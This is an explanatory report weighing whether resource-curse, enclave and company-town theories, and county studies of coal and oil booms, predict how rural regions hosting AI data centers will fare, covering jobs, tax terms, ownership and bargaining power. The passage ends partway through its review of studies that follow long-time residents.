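# Resource-curse and company-town histories as guides for regions hosting AI data centers

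## What data centers bring to a place, and why people compare them to mines

A data center is a large building full of computers that store and process data for services such as online banking, streaming video and AI models. Demand for AI has led companies to build far bigger ones and to look for land well outside the cities. The Daily Yonder's *The Yonder Report* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that two-thirds of new data centers will be built in rural places. Some of those places used to live off coal or gas, and their residents disagree about whether the new industry will leave them as the old ones did. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 moratoria (temporary bans) and other restrictions that local governments in 445 counties adopted between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. Voters rejected all 42 data center proposals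 on the November 2026 ballots.

The kind of data center matters to the host region, the town or county where it stands. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, describes two main commercial kinds. The owner of a colocation data center rents out space, often to twenty or more tenants, and supplies power, cooling and security, while the tenants bring their own computers and staff. A hyperscale data center serves a single large technology company, such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, which owns or leases the site. Colocation sites need to be close to their tenants' customers because data takes longer to travel farther. Training an AI model does not require this, so remote counties can compete for the work.

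Engineers measure the size of data centers in megawatts of electrical power. JLARC found that the typical data center had grown from a few megawatts to more than 100, and that some planned campuses (several buildings on one property) will draw well over 1,000. Conversions into numbers of homes are somewhat unreliable. EPIC's *Data Centers in Kentucky* (2026), a guide from that state's energy planning commission, equates 100 megawatts with about 80,000 homes, while JLARC's comparisons imply 25,000 to 40,000. The estimates probably differ because a home uses far less power on average than it does during the hours of highest demand.

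### From land option to replacement servers

A project usually begins before residents hear of it. Developers buy options on land, the right to purchase it later, and negotiate confidentially over power lines and tax breaks. Many send inquiries to several states at once, so EPIC advises officials to judge how serious a developer is by whether it has paid for engineering studies, gained control of the site, applied for permits, and signed an electricity contract. The sums offered can startle a farming county. In early 2026, Darbro writes, the Kentucky farmers Ida Huddleston and Delsia Bare turned down $26 million for land that a developer wanted for a 2,000-acre data center.

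About 1,500 workers are on a data center site at the height of construction. One building takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to JLARC, and a full campus takes five years or more. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the developer Vantage broke ground in 2025 on four hyperscale buildings across roughly 672 acres. Construction there is expected to end in 2028, according to Data Center Frontier's *Land and Expand*.

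Most construction workers leave when the building is finished. JLARC's industry contacts put the permanent staff of a typical 250,000-square-foot data center at about 50, half of them contract workers such as electricians, pipefitters and guards. That is about one worker for every 5,000 square feet, compared with one for every 650 in some distribution centers.

A data center building lasts much longer than the computers inside it. Operators replace the computers about every five years, and some AI hardware may lose its value sooner. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the big firms spread the cost of AI chips and related equipment over five or six years in their accounts, while one investor estimated that the hardware stays economically useful for only about three. Owners of steel mills and railroads spread their costs over 40 to 45 years. According to JLARC, companies choosing a site look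 at costs over 15 to 20 years, which would cover three or four generations of computers. Each time owners replace the computers, they could put the new ones somewhere else.

### How money comes in and goes out

The benefit to a host region depends on several separate flows, and people on both sides tend to cite whichever one supports their case.

- Construction crews and permanent staff earn wages, which in Virginia are average or better. The local share depends on where those workers live and shop.
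- Purchases from local firms come mostly during construction. JLARC found that construction took about 20 percent of data center investment in Virginia, much of it spent with in-state businesses, while computers and mechanical equipment took 68 percent, most of it spent with companies elsewhere.
- Land sales pay the landowner, usually once. That may be a farming family or a distant corporation.
- Local governments collect property tax on the land and buildings, and in Virginia also on the equipment inside. Computers lose taxable value quickly, and each replacement restores it.
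- An abatement is a tax cut or waiver that a government offers to attract a project. Kentucky, for example, offers sales-tax breaks that can run for up to 50 years, as the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy reports, though it had approved no project for them by May 2026.
- The data center pays the utility for electricity and often for water. If the utility builds new power lines for the site and the contract does not make the data center cover them, the cost lands on everyone else's bills.
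- Profits go to shareholders and lenders, few of whom live nearby.

A mine has most of these flows too, which is one reason the comparison comes so easily.

### The vocabulary of the older industries

The *resource curse* is the disputed finding that places rich in natural resources end up poorer, or grow more slowly, than similar places without them. Richard Auty introduced the term in 1993 for developing countries. Nigeria is a common example because poverty has persisted there through decades of oil exports. The review *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026) leaves open whether the curse is as widespread as economists once believed.

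An *enclave economy* is an export industry with few local suppliers, customers or owners, so little of its income stays in the area. An example is a copper mine that imports its machinery, ships its ore out on its own railway and sends its profits abroad. *Absentee ownership* means that people or companies based elsewhere own local land or firms. According to Joe Childers, an environmental lawyer quoted in The Lexington Times' *Are data centers the new coal mines of Kentucky?*, out-of-state corporations still hold much of the land in Eastern Kentucky.

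In a *company town*, one employer owns most of the housing, shops and services. In the 1880s and 1890s, a railroad-car maker at Pullman, near Chicago, both employed its workers and rented them their homes. In a *boom town*, population and prices jump when an industry arrives and often drop when it leaves, as happened with shale oil in Williston, North Dakota.

### Who makes the comparison

Ownership is the main worry in Kentucky. The Lexington Times column, from June 2026, describes a new industry with out-of-state owners who come to a struggling region, collect tax incentives and promise some jobs. Childers adds a direct link to mining. Strip mining left level ground that suits data centers, so the corporations that profited from the coal can profit again from the site. The writer Jim Branscome says the region "is being recolonized for its electricity and its empty land". The columnist grants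 that the comparison is imperfect and sees one clear difference in that residents are fighting back this time. Officials in Pikeville are considering a $250 million data center with 40 permanent jobs, and have hired a firm to work out its costs and benefits.

In Pennsylvania, the comparison draws on memories of lost jobs. RealClearPennsylvania's *Data Centers Are a Repeat of History in PA's Coal Region* describes how, in the 1920s, a large anthracite (hard coal) company replaced scattered coal-processing plants with two giant electric ones and shut the mines that no longer fitted. Mahanoy City lost six of its seven collieries. The writer sees the same pursuit of efficiency, directed from far away, in the region's warehouses and now in proposed data centers. The warning fits warehouses, which are often the largest local employers, better than it fits data centers. Mahanoy City collapsed because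 thousands of families depended on mine wages, whereas closing a data center with 50 workers would eliminate few jobs. The closure could still deprive a county of tax revenue it had come to rely on.

Others fear what data centers will leave behind. In ReImagine Appalachia's *Data Centers* (2026), a coalition member who spent years campaigning for money to clean up abandoned mines warns that today's sites could be derelict within a decade if the AI boom is a bubble. At a meeting in Boyd County, Kentucky, resident Rachel Wilson asked when the boom would bust and who would pay for it. Salon (2025) reports that West Virginians who ask how long the companies will stay receive redacted permits.

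Sean O'Leary turned these worries into an economic argument in December 2025, in the Ohio River Valley Institute's *The Appalachianization of America's Economy*. His evidence comes from 30 counties of northern Appalachia, home to almost two million people, where fracking (breaking rock with high-pressure fluid to release gas) set off a boom after 2008. Output in these counties grew much faster than the nation's, yet they lost jobs and population, and personal income grew at two-thirds of the national rate. Residents' income, once equal to the counties' output, fell to 64 percent of it.

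O'Leary's explanation is that gas production needs a lot of capital and few workers, and that the drillers bought much of their specialized labor and materials from established firms elsewhere. Nearly all the income from the gas therefore went to investors. Data centers share these traits, as do the gas wells and power plants that supply them, so O'Leary expects the same gap between high output and flat local incomes. "Appalachianization" refers to that gap spreading to the rest of the country.

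The weakness in O'Leary's analysis is that it compares the 30 counties with the whole United States, even though, as O'Leary concedes, most of them were struggling before the gas came. The figures show that a very large boom did not end those struggles. Finding out whether the counties would have done better or worse without it would require comparing them with similar counties that had no gas.

In *Appalachianization update*, a 2026 follow-up, O'Leary adds that the output of the US Information sector has almost tripled since 2005 while its employment has fallen. This is weak support, because the sector also includes newspapers, broadcasters and telephone companies, which have shed workers for other reasons. O'Leary's argument about taxes is more useful. O'Leary thinks that taxes on data centers could bring host communities large windfalls, but that many states and counties are waiving them.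 The prediction therefore applies to places that tax data centers lightly.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, uses the harsher term "corporate extractivism". In *The Problem of Data Centers*, it argues that companies take tax revenue, power, water and land from places already short of money and give back very little. The institute cites an Indiana utility's own report that data centers create one-hundredth as many jobs per unit of power as other industries, and it objects to nondisclosure agreements that shut out the public and sometimes local officials. Most of these complaints are about the terms of a deal, which vary from county to county.

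### Who rejects it, or sees a revival

Tate (2026), in *Eastern Kentucky welcomes data centers in hopes they make up for coal*, found that many people in Kentucky's former coal country welcome data centers and hope they will bring in money.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Transform Communities By Adaptive Reuse of Legacy Coal Infrastructure* proposes that federal, state and tribal governments identify abandoned mine sites and prepare them for data centers. Many of these sites already have power lines, rail links and heavy-duty roads, and some are flat. Under the plan, property taxes would replace declining coal taxes, new firms would gather around the data centers, and extraction would give way to a "knowledge economy." Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, make a similar point about retired coal power plants, which often have grid and water connections and workers nearby.

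There are reasons to doubt the plan. The federation admits that no data center company has yet reclaimed a coal mine. Its evidence for spin-off growth comes from Northern Virginia, which had fiber-optic networks, federal agencies as customers and a cluster of internet firms long before the AI boom. JLARC doubts that many distressed counties, above all in Southwest Virginia, have the high-voltage lines and large flat sites that developers want. A study that Fortune (2026) described in July also offers early evidence that location matters for jobs, finding gains in metropolitan counties but negligible ones in less populous places.

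Some critics accept part of the idea. In October 2026 ReImagine Appalachia, the coalition that had warned of derelict sites, published *Can Brownfields Be a Sensible Choice for Data Centers*, which supports building on old industrial land provided communities do not undercut one another to win projects.

Planners tend to use precedents other than mines. In the American Planning Association's *Data Centers and the Future of Economic Development*, David Morley compares data centers to big-box stores, e-commerce warehouses and solar farms, which were also large, conspicuous and new, and also met opposition. He cites the researcher Andy Masley's comparison of the backlash to a moral panic, and writes that the harms are real but milder than usually portrayed. If warehouses are the right precedent, a county should worry about zoning, noise and tax terms, and has little reason to fear a century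 of coalfield poverty. Brookings' *The local implications of data centers for rural communities in the US* (2026), published after a January 2026 symposium on rural data centers, lists unresolved questions, including which past industry the boom most resembles.

### What it means to test the analogy

A data center resembles a mine in some ways and a warehouse in others, so resemblance alone cannot show whether the history of mining regions is a useful guide. That history is useful only if the mechanism blamed for the damage there actually caused it and also operates around data centers.

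The comparison may fit better in some respects than in others. Pullman could control its workers because it was both their employer and their landlord, but a data center with 50 staff who live where they like lacks that control. The leakage O'Leary describes seems a closer match, since much of the spending in Virginia goes to equipment makers elsewhere, though a county can recover some of the money by taxing the equipment. Bargaining also differs, because coal companies had to go where the coal was, while Miklian points out that data centers are much freer to locate elsewhere. A developer can therefore play counties against one another until it builds, after which it can't move its buildings.

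A place can still be at risk when one of the mechanisms that harmed mining towns is missing. Coal mines close when the seam runs out or the price of coal falls. A data center has no seam to run out, but its owner can decide not to buy the next set of computers.

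## Seven predictions from the theory of extractive economies

Economists and historians have explained the troubles of mining regions in several ways, and a data center can fit some of these explanations but not others. Together, the explanations yield seven predictions for a host region: crowding out, weak linkages, a construction slump, budget dependence, outside ownership, employer control and unequal bargaining. Many of these writers had whole countries in mind, so their theories need some adjustment to apply to a county.

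### Crowding out

A boom in one industry can shrink others. Economists call this *Dutch disease*, after the effect of natural gas on factories in the Netherlands. Corden and Neary's *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (1982) sets out the standard model, which has three sectors: energy, manufacturing and services. World markets fix the prices of energy and manufactured goods, while local supply and demand set the price of services such as haircuts and house repairs. The boom begins when energy production suddenly becomes more profitable.

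Energy firms draw workers out of factories and service firms, which raises wages everywhere. This is the labor-movement effect. People who earn more from the boom also spend part of the money on services. Service prices rise, so service firms can pay more, and wages go up again. This is the spending effect. Factories have to match the higher wages but can't raise their prices, because they compete with factories elsewhere, so they cut production. Workers don't necessarily gain either, because their pay buys more manufactured goods but may buy fewer services.

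Corden and Neary found that a boom is certain to shrink manufacturing when labor is the only input that can move between industries, but not when capital can move too. A smaller factory sector is not a loss in itself, since the boom in their model raises the country's total income. The decline does lasting harm only if the factories benefited their neighbors, for example by training workers whose skills spread to other firms.

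*Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?* (Allcott and Keniston, 2014) applies the argument to American counties. Counties don't have their own currencies, but higher local wages hurt their factories the way a stronger currency hurts a country's. Newcomers looking for work limit the wage increase. The paper also distinguishes manufacturers that sell outside the county, which suffer, from those that sell within it, which may gain from the extra demand.

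Corden and Neary say that the mechanism applies equally well outside extractive industries, when advanced industries displace older ones, as in Ireland or Switzerland. It requires a boom that hires many local workers or gives residents a lot of new income. The model also assumes full employment. Where many people are out of work, a new employer can hire without drawing workers away from factories.

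### Weak linkages

In 1958 the development economist Albert Hirschman asked how one industry gives rise to others. The industry's orders from local suppliers are *backward linkages*, and the businesses that use its product are *forward linkages*. In 1977 Hirschman added *consumption linkages*, which come from spending by people who earn their living in the industry, and *fiscal linkages*, which come from taxing the industry and investing the money. Horesh pointed out in *Where have all the Linkages Gone?* that economists can measure the original two from tables of what industries buy from one another, but have no such method for the wider definition.

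Mines tend to bring little business to local manufacturers because their machinery is complicated and cheaper to make in a few industrial centers. Hans Singer argued in 1950 that foreign-owned mines and plantations in poor countries were economically part of their owners' home countries.

Jonathan Levin's example of such an enclave was guano, the dried seabird dung that Peru sold as fertilizer. Peru shipped about eleven million tons of it between the 1840s and 1880, for more than $750 million. Gootenberg's *Imagining Development* (1993) recounts Levin's argument that foreign firms financed the trade, imported laborers dug the beds, and the elite spent the money that reached Peru on imports. Shane Hunt later calculated that the Peruvian government and its local contractors had kept 71 percent of final sales, which makes guano a poor example of an enclave. Hunt attributed Peru's failure to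 develop to a distorted exchange rate, indiscriminate free trade, and large, risky state investments.

Ghana's gold mines fit the theory better. Horesh found that the mines imported their equipment and that profits and salaries sent abroad may have amounted to more than a third of gross export earnings. But the mines also brought a railway to the coast that opened up the west of the country to other trade, so an enclave can leave useful infrastructure behind.

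The prediction applies to a data center if it buys most of its equipment elsewhere, has few staff to spend wages locally, and sells a product that nobody nearby needs to process. The last condition is easy to meet because computing travels by fiber-optic cable, so most customers have no reason to locate nearby.

### Construction slump

This prediction has no single source but follows from projects that take many people to build and few to run. When construction crews arrive, rents, wages and shop sales go up. *Coal Mining, Economic Development, and the Natural Resource Curse* (Betz, Farren and colleagues, 2014) describes how more firms and residents follow until higher wages and land costs cancel out the advantage of being there. Meanwhile, landlords build apartments and shopkeepers take out loans, and the apartments and debts remain after the crews leave.

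Local employment may fall more in a bust than it rises in a boom. Betz and colleagues cite a study of Appalachian coal in which ten extra mining jobs came with two extra local jobs during the boom, while ten lost mining jobs came with 3.5 lost local jobs during the bust.

A data center can cause a slump only if its construction crew is large compared with the town and lives there, since commuters spend most of their pay at home. Local businesses must also expand as though the demand will last. That mistake is easier to avoid than in a coal town, because a construction schedule has an end date, while nobody knows when the price of coal will fall. But a confidentiality agreement can keep that date from the people who most need it, and a run of new campuses can postpone the slump for years.

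### Budget dependence

A government that receives a windfall can cut other taxes, hire staff and take on debt. If the income then drops, the government still has to pay the salaries and debts. Any volatile source of revenue can cause this trouble, but a mine is also certain to run out.

Hartwick's rule addresses what a government should do with such income. Hartwick (1976), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, modeled an economy that produces goods with labor, man-made capital and a mineral in limited supply. The rent on the mineral is roughly what it earns beyond the cost of extracting it. If people invest exactly that rent in new capital and consume the rest of their income, consumption per person stays constant as the mineral runs down, because the growing stock of capital makes up for the loss. A town that pays its running costs out of coal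 rent is therefore using up its capital.

The result depends on strong conditions. In *The Hartwick Rule*, Asheim and Buchholz (2000) list constant technology, constant population and competitive markets that price every kind of capital, including natural resources. They also show that an economy can follow the rule for a while and still consume more than it can sustain. No county meets the conditions, so the rule gives local officials a rough guide, which is to invest income from an asset that will not last.

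Hirschman thought foreign-owned enclaves were easy to tax, so he expected their fiscal linkages to be the strongest, but he doubted that governments would have a sensible plan for the money when it arrived. Horesh checked the claim about taxation against Ghana's figures for 1960 and found that the mining industry paid about 7 percent of its export value in tax, while the cocoa industry, built on small farmers, paid more than 30 percent.

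A host region becomes dependent on a data center only if it taxes the data center, relies on the revenue for a large part of its budget, and could lose it. A county that has waived the taxes gives up the revenue but avoids this risk.

### Outside ownership

When a site's owners live elsewhere, the region loses both the profit and control over whether the site expands, cuts back or closes. Shareholders can spend or reinvest the profit wherever they like. Managers at a distant head office compare the site with all their others and have little reason to consider how a closure would affect the town. Singer's and Levin's work on enclaves mainly covers the loss of profit, but the loss of control matters even when a site makes no profit.

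When profit leaves a region, the region's loss is any rent it contains, meaning whatever the site earns beyond what its owners needed to keep it in use. Part of the profit is not a loss, because it repays the outsiders who raised the billion dollars to build a data center, which few rural counties could do. Land over a rich coal seam earns rent because of the coal beneath it. The prediction applies to a data center in the same way only if its location also earns something extra, for instance through cheap power, a ready grid connection or a tax break, and the owner keeps that extra income.

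### Employer control

A *monopsony* is a market with one dominant buyer. Joan Robinson brought the word into economics in 1933, and its main use has been for labor. An employer facing little competition has to raise pay to attract one more worker, and usually has to pay existing workers the higher rate too. Holding wages down and hiring fewer people can therefore be more profitable. In the textbook version,

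wage = value of the last worker's output × e / (1 + e)

where e is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when the firm raises pay by 1 percent. If e is 4, workers earn 80 percent of what they add. If e is 1, because there is nowhere else to work, they earn half. A company town tightens the employer's hold further, since a worker who quits may lose a home as well as a job.

The prediction applies only where an employer hires a large share of local workers and those workers can't easily go elsewhere. It is stronger if the employer also owns the housing, but that is not essential.

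### Unequal bargaining

Two theories deal with how a region fares in dividing up the money. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, start with people inside the country. Entrepreneurs can either produce goods or "grab", which means going after resource income through political influence or corruption, and each does whatever pays better. The quality of institutions is a number, λ, equal to the resource income a producer gets for every dollar a grabber gets. At 0 the grabbers take everything. At 1 there is nothing to gain by grabbing. Everyone sticks to production as long as λ is at least

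λ* = R / (R + P)

where R is the resource rent and P is the total profit entrepreneurs would make if all of them produced. With a rent of 20 and profits of 80, the threshold is 0.2. If the rent rises to 80, the threshold rises to 0.5, and institutions that used to be good enough no longer are. Below the threshold, extra rent makes the country poorer. It tempts producers into grabbing, and each one who leaves reduces demand for what the others make.

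Mehlum and colleagues compared 42 countries with large resource exports between 1965 and 1990. In the half with weaker institutions, countries that depended more on resources grew more slowly. In the other half, there was no significant relationship. Each half had only 21 countries, but the pattern held after they controlled for other influences. The theory applies to a host region only if a data center brings in enough money, through land deals, contracts and tax breaks, to make seeking influence more profitable than ordinary business, and if the local government lets people profit that way.

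Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies, describes the *obsolescing bargain*, in which the bargaining advantage shifts from the investor to the host. Before a company invests, it can walk away, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has sunk its money into shafts and railways that it can't move, the host can raise taxes or demand a share of ownership, and the original deal goes out of date.

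The hosts in Vernon's theory were national governments, which can change their own laws. An American county has only the powers its state grants, and a signed agreement may bind it for decades. If a host region has no legal right to reopen the terms, it gains little from the fact that the developer can't easily leave.

### Where a data center departs from a mine

Five differences change how these theories carry over.

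A mine uses up the thing that made its site valuable, while a data center leaves the land and power lines in place. Its cooling can deplete groundwater, though, if it draws water faster than the aquifer refills. Apart from groundwater, Hartwick's rule, which calls for investing the rents from an exhaustible resource, does not strictly apply. But a county's revenue still depends on the owner buying new computers, so investing part of it is prudent.

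The developer can choose among many places, so the most it will pay a county is the site's extra value over the next-best one. If building there saves $30 million and the county demands $40 million, the developer will build elsewhere. Two nearly identical counties bidding against each other can drive the payment toward zero. The shortage of sites with a quick grid connection helps counties that have one, though part of the benefit may go to the utility or the landowner.

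Vernon's theory applies to only part of the investment, because the building is fixed but the owner can withhold the next set of servers. The host's hold over the company comes from the cost and delay of replacing the building and its power connection somewhere else. The computers don't add to that hold, because the owner would soon have to replace them wherever they were. A mining company also has to keep spending on equipment, but it can't use that equipment to mine the same seam in another county.

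Data centers have few permanent staff, so the labor-movement effect is close to negligible after construction. Corden and Neary noted that in such cases a boom works mainly through the spending effect. This too will be small if the profits leave the region. The small workforce also largely rules out employer control and makes weak linkages more likely.

Data centers use a lot of power, grid capacity, land and sometimes water. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, conclude that the effects depend on the local electricity, water and land-use systems as well as the building's design.

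Data centers could also crowd out other industries through their use of electricity. Corden and Neary call the mobile input in their model labor but note that it could stand for something else. If it is electricity, a data center can take a large share of the available supply, which raises the price or stops new connections. A nearby factory that sells at national prices can't pass on the cost, so it would lose business even if none of its workers left for the data center. This happens only if supply is slow to expand or other customers have to pay for the expansion.

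### How much of the value stays

Several of the predictions bear on one quantity, the share of the value produced at a site that stays in the host region:

retained share = (wages paid to residents + purchases from local firms + local taxes) / value produced

All the numbers in the following comparison are invented. The mine employs 400 residents at $90,000 a year, and the campus employs 120 at $100,000. The campus appears twice, once with most of its local taxes waived and once paying them in full.

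| Per year | Mine | Campus, taxes waived | Campus, full taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value produced | $200 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Wages to residents | $36 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Purchases from local firms | $24 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Local taxes | $10 million | $5 million | $60 million |
| Total that stays | $70 million | $25 million | $80 million |
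| Retained share | 35% | 2.5% | 8% |

The mine leaves a far larger share in the county in either case, but the fully taxed campus leaves more dollars, which matter more to residents than the share does. If the price of computing doubled and nothing else changed, the campus's share would fall from 8 to 4 percent without making anyone in the county poorer. A low share is a sign of an enclave and shows how much more a host might ask for, but it is a poor measure of whether the host gained.

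Just over half of the money the mine leaves behind is miners' wages, which go straight to households. Three-quarters of the money the fully taxed campus leaves behind is tax, so the benefit depends on how officials use it, as it did with Peru's guano money.

Real figures would be harder to pin down. When a technology company uses its own data center, the computing has no sale price, so an analyst has to estimate its value, perhaps from what a tenant would pay to rent the same computers. Part of that value only covers wear on the machines. If the campus used up $400 million of computers a year, the value left would be $600 million and the fully taxed share would be about 13 percent. Counting the full amount of purchases from local firms overstates what the region keeps, because a hardware store that sells a contractor $1,000 of pipe has already paid a distant manufacturer for most of it. Higher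 electricity bills, the cost of new roads and the lost output of a factory that could not get power would also have to be subtracted from the total.

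## What county comparisons show about coal, oil and gas

Most of the early statistical support for the resource curse came from comparisons between countries. Sachs and Warner (1997), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, measured the 1970 export earnings of 95 developing countries from farm products, minerals and fuels, as a share of each economy. Countries with a high share tended to grow more slowly over the next twenty years, even after controlling for other influences on growth. Sachs and Warner later argued in *The curse of natural resources* that geography and climate did not explain the pattern. They suspected that high prices in resource-rich countries had kept them from growing through exports.

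The claim weakened when other economists reworked the comparison. Raw materials can make up a large share of a country's economy because it has a lot of oil or because it has little else, so slow development may cause the high share. Allcott and Keniston list several studies that used other methods and reached different results, including one in which Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte used outside predictors of resource wealth to avoid this problem. They also cite a 2011 review by Frederick van der Ploeg, who found that the evidence depends on which countries, years and definitions a researcher picks. He recommended comparing places within one country, which differ in fewer other ways.

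Those comparisons are also closer to the choice a county faces. Most are quasi-experiments, which compare places hit by an outside event with similar places that were not. The 1973 oil embargo, for example, drove up the price of coal. No Kentucky county caused the embargo, and geology had already determined which counties would benefit.

### Appalachian coal in the 1970s and 1980s

Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2004), in *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust*, studied counties in Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. They compared 32 counties that drew at least a tenth of their earnings from coal in 1969 with 139 counties of roughly similar population that had no coal in the ground. They left counties with a little coal out of both groups.

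Employment grew 2.0 percentage points a year faster in the coal counties than in the comparison counties from 1970 to 1977, and 2.7 points a year slower from 1983 to 1989. In between, when the coal price was fairly stable, the two groups grew at about the same rate, which is a good sign that coal caused the gaps. Adding up the yearly gaps suggests that coal counties had about 17 percent more jobs at the end of the boom than they would have had without it, and about 3 percent fewer by 1989.

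Each new mining job brought 0.174 jobs in construction, shops and services, and each lost mining job eliminated 0.349. These figures measure changes from one year to the next, so they understate the effect if businesses take a few years to open or fail. When Black and colleagues looked at five-year changes, the figures rose to 0.72 in the boom and 1.10 in the bust. They think the bust did more damage partly because it drove out more people than the boom brought in.

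Manufacturing employment fell slightly during the boom, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. This is the weakest part of the study, because manufacturing supplied 27.7 percent of earnings in the comparison counties in 1969 and only 14.6 percent in the coal counties. An area that had long specialized in coal may have had few factories left to lose.

Residents gained while the boom lasted. During the 1970s, wages outside mining rose 5.8 percent more in the coal areas than in the comparison areas, and poverty fell.

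### The mine closures of the 2010s

Cheap gas from fracking closed more than half of Appalachia's coal mines between 2011 and 2016. *The Local Economic Impact of Coal Mine Closures* (Nason, Scavette and Stephens, 2026), a Philadelphia Fed working paper, compares 81 counties that had a net loss of mines with 39 coal counties that did not. Because both groups had coal, the comparison partly avoids the problem with factories in the earlier study.

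By 2016 the counties with closures had 4 percent fewer jobs, 8 percent less in total wages and 14 percent less output than they would otherwise have had. By 2021 these losses had grown to 6, 10 and 17 percent. The unemployment rate rose by 0.9 percentage points and then eased. It eased because people left the labor force, so a falling rate can be a misleading sign of recovery.

These effects are strikingly large, given that the median county lost only 97 mining jobs, about as many as two typical data centers employ. Each percentage point of coal's share of a county's jobs in 2011 was associated with a 1.4 percent fall in total jobs by 2021. That implies a loss of less than 2 percent in the median county, where coal provided 1.2 percent of jobs, and more than 20 percent in the most dependent tenth of counties, where it provided at least 16.5 percent.

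Nason and colleagues estimate a job-loss multiplier of 1.6 after five years and 2.0 after ten, meaning that by 2021 one other job had been lost for every coal job lost. They describe this as roughly triple the effect in the 1980s and attribute the increase mainly to pay. Miners earned 53 percent more than other local workers in 1986 and 102 percent more in 2011, so each lost job reduced spending by more.

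The tripling is doubtful because it compares a ten-year figure with the one-year figure of 0.349. The five-year figure for the 1980s, 1.10, is higher than the 0.6 other jobs that Nason and colleagues find over five years. But their figure is probably too low, because they divide the job losses by all the coal jobs that the affected counties had in 2011, including those that survived. If 57 percent of those coal jobs had gone by 2016, as in the region as a whole, the loss is about 1.8 other jobs for each coal job that disappeared. Together, these figures suggest that in both busts each lost coal job led to the loss of one to two others within five years.

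### Oil and gas counties

The evidence on oil is more encouraging, at least on average. Allcott and Keniston estimated how much oil and gas each American county had in the ground in 1960, including deposits not yet discovered. They used this measure rather than production because a struggling county might be more willing to allow drilling. They followed the counties from 1969 to 2014, through two booms and the bust between them.

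When national oil and gas employment rose about 2.7-fold, a county with one standard deviation more oil and gas (a measure of how much counties typically differ) gained 2.8 percent in jobs and 1.8 percent in earnings per worker. Manufacturing jobs also rose, by 2.9 percent, because many factories supplied the drillers or sold to local customers. Only factories whose goods travel long distances cut back, as the theory of Dutch disease predicts. By 1997 the bust had erased both the gains and the losses, and factories in oil counties were as productive as those elsewhere.

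Over the whole period, real wages averaged about 1.0 percent higher in a county with one standard deviation more oil and gas than in other counties. They were only 0.4 percent higher than they would likely have been in the same county without the extra oil and gas. The second figure is smaller because oil counties tend to be near one another, so each also benefits from its neighbors' booms. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a county deciding whether to ban drilling, since its neighbors can drill either way.

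Jacobsen and Parker (2016), in *Resource booms leave regions worse off once they fade out*, found worse effects in the American West. They compared oil-rich counties with nearby rural counties that had no oil, from 1969 to 1998. At the boom's peak, income per head was more than 10 percent above its earlier level. After the bust, it settled about 6 percent below where it would have been without the boom, and claims for unemployment payments never returned to their old level.

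Farm profits fell during the boom, which suggests some crowding out, but Jacobsen and Parker blame the lasting damage mostly on bad investments. Residents had invested money and training in trades that only the boom could support, and were slow to leave when it ended. Even so, Jacobsen and Parker judge the total effect over the full period to be arguably positive. Their disagreement with Allcott and Keniston is therefore mainly about the aftermath. It may reflect the size of the booms studied, since one standard deviation of extra oil is a mild exposure compared with living in a western boom town.

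### Coal over a century

*Local Economic Impacts of Coal Mining in the United States* (Matheis, 2016) matches coal production records for American counties from 1870 to 1970 with census data. A million tons mined over the previous ten years, which took about 125 miners in the 1920s, was associated with 209 more residents. A million tons mined in the decade before that was associated with 90 more, and a million tons mined a further decade back with 62 fewer. The later loss was smaller than the earlier gains, so coal did not empty these counties on average. The loss in the third decade appears only after 1930, when machines were replacing miners.

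Matheis found that coal mining had little effect on the number of factory jobs, so population growth left fewer of them per resident. Factory earnings rose by 0.8 percent in the first decade for each million tons of coal, but about half of that gain later disappeared. Cheap rail transport probably let factories burn the coal without moving near the mine.

Betz and colleagues review other long-run studies, whose findings differ. Guy Michaels found that southern counties above large oil fields had higher incomes, more people and better infrastructure by 1990 than other southern counties, though the advantage began to shrink around 1960. In Appalachia, Douglas and Walker found that income per head grew 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year more slowly between 1970 and 2009 in counties that had ever produced coal. Over 39 years, that gap compounds to 11 to 14 percent. Deaton and Niman found that mining jobs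 lowered poverty in Appalachia at the time but were associated with higher poverty ten years later.

Betz and colleagues studied coal between 1990 and 2010, when the industry needed far fewer workers than before. They found no strong evidence of a resource curse, but coal counties had slower population growth and weaker entrepreneurship, which could hold them back later.

### Following people instead of places

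A county's average income can rise without any long-time resident earning more. Well-paid newcomers raise the average, and so do older people who put off retirement. Officials deciding whether to welcome an industry presumably care more about existing residents than about the average, and a few researchers have found ways to follow them.

Jacobsen, Parker and Winikoff (2019), in *Are Resource Booms a Blessing or a Curse?*, used a survey that has tracked the same American households for decades. They overestimated residents' gains from the 1970s oil boom when they didn't correct for people moving in, apparently because migrants gained more. *Local residents living in oil-dependent counties experienced long-term effects*, from USDA's Economic Research Service, gives later results from the same project. Households in oil counties gained about $5,000 a year from 1975 to 1979 and $6,900 a year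 from 1980 to 1984, compared with similar households elsewhere. They then lost more than $8,000 a year from 1985 to 1992.

By 2012 the average household was $7,600 behind in total. All of the loss fell on people aged 25 to 54. Older heads of household were about 15 percent less likely to retire between 1989 and 1992, so the older group avoided a net loss partly by working longer.

The $7,600 net loss is uncertain because it is the difference between gains of roughly $60,000 and slightly larger losses, so a small error in either could reverse its sign. The 2019 version of the study also contained tentative evidence of losses of about $7,000 a year during the 1990s, but the later version shows no effect after 1993. The study is much stronger evidence that the bust cancelled the gains from the boom than that people ended up worse off.

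Locals have fared better in the fracking boom so far. Han, Winters and Betz (2026), in *Do Prior Residents Benefit from Energy Booms?*, used confidential census records to identify people born in rural counties that later had a lot of fracking. They compared these people's earnings with those of people born in rural counties that had no fracking and were more than 100 miles from any county with a lot of it. Birthplace is a useful basis for the comparison because nobody chose it in response to the boom.

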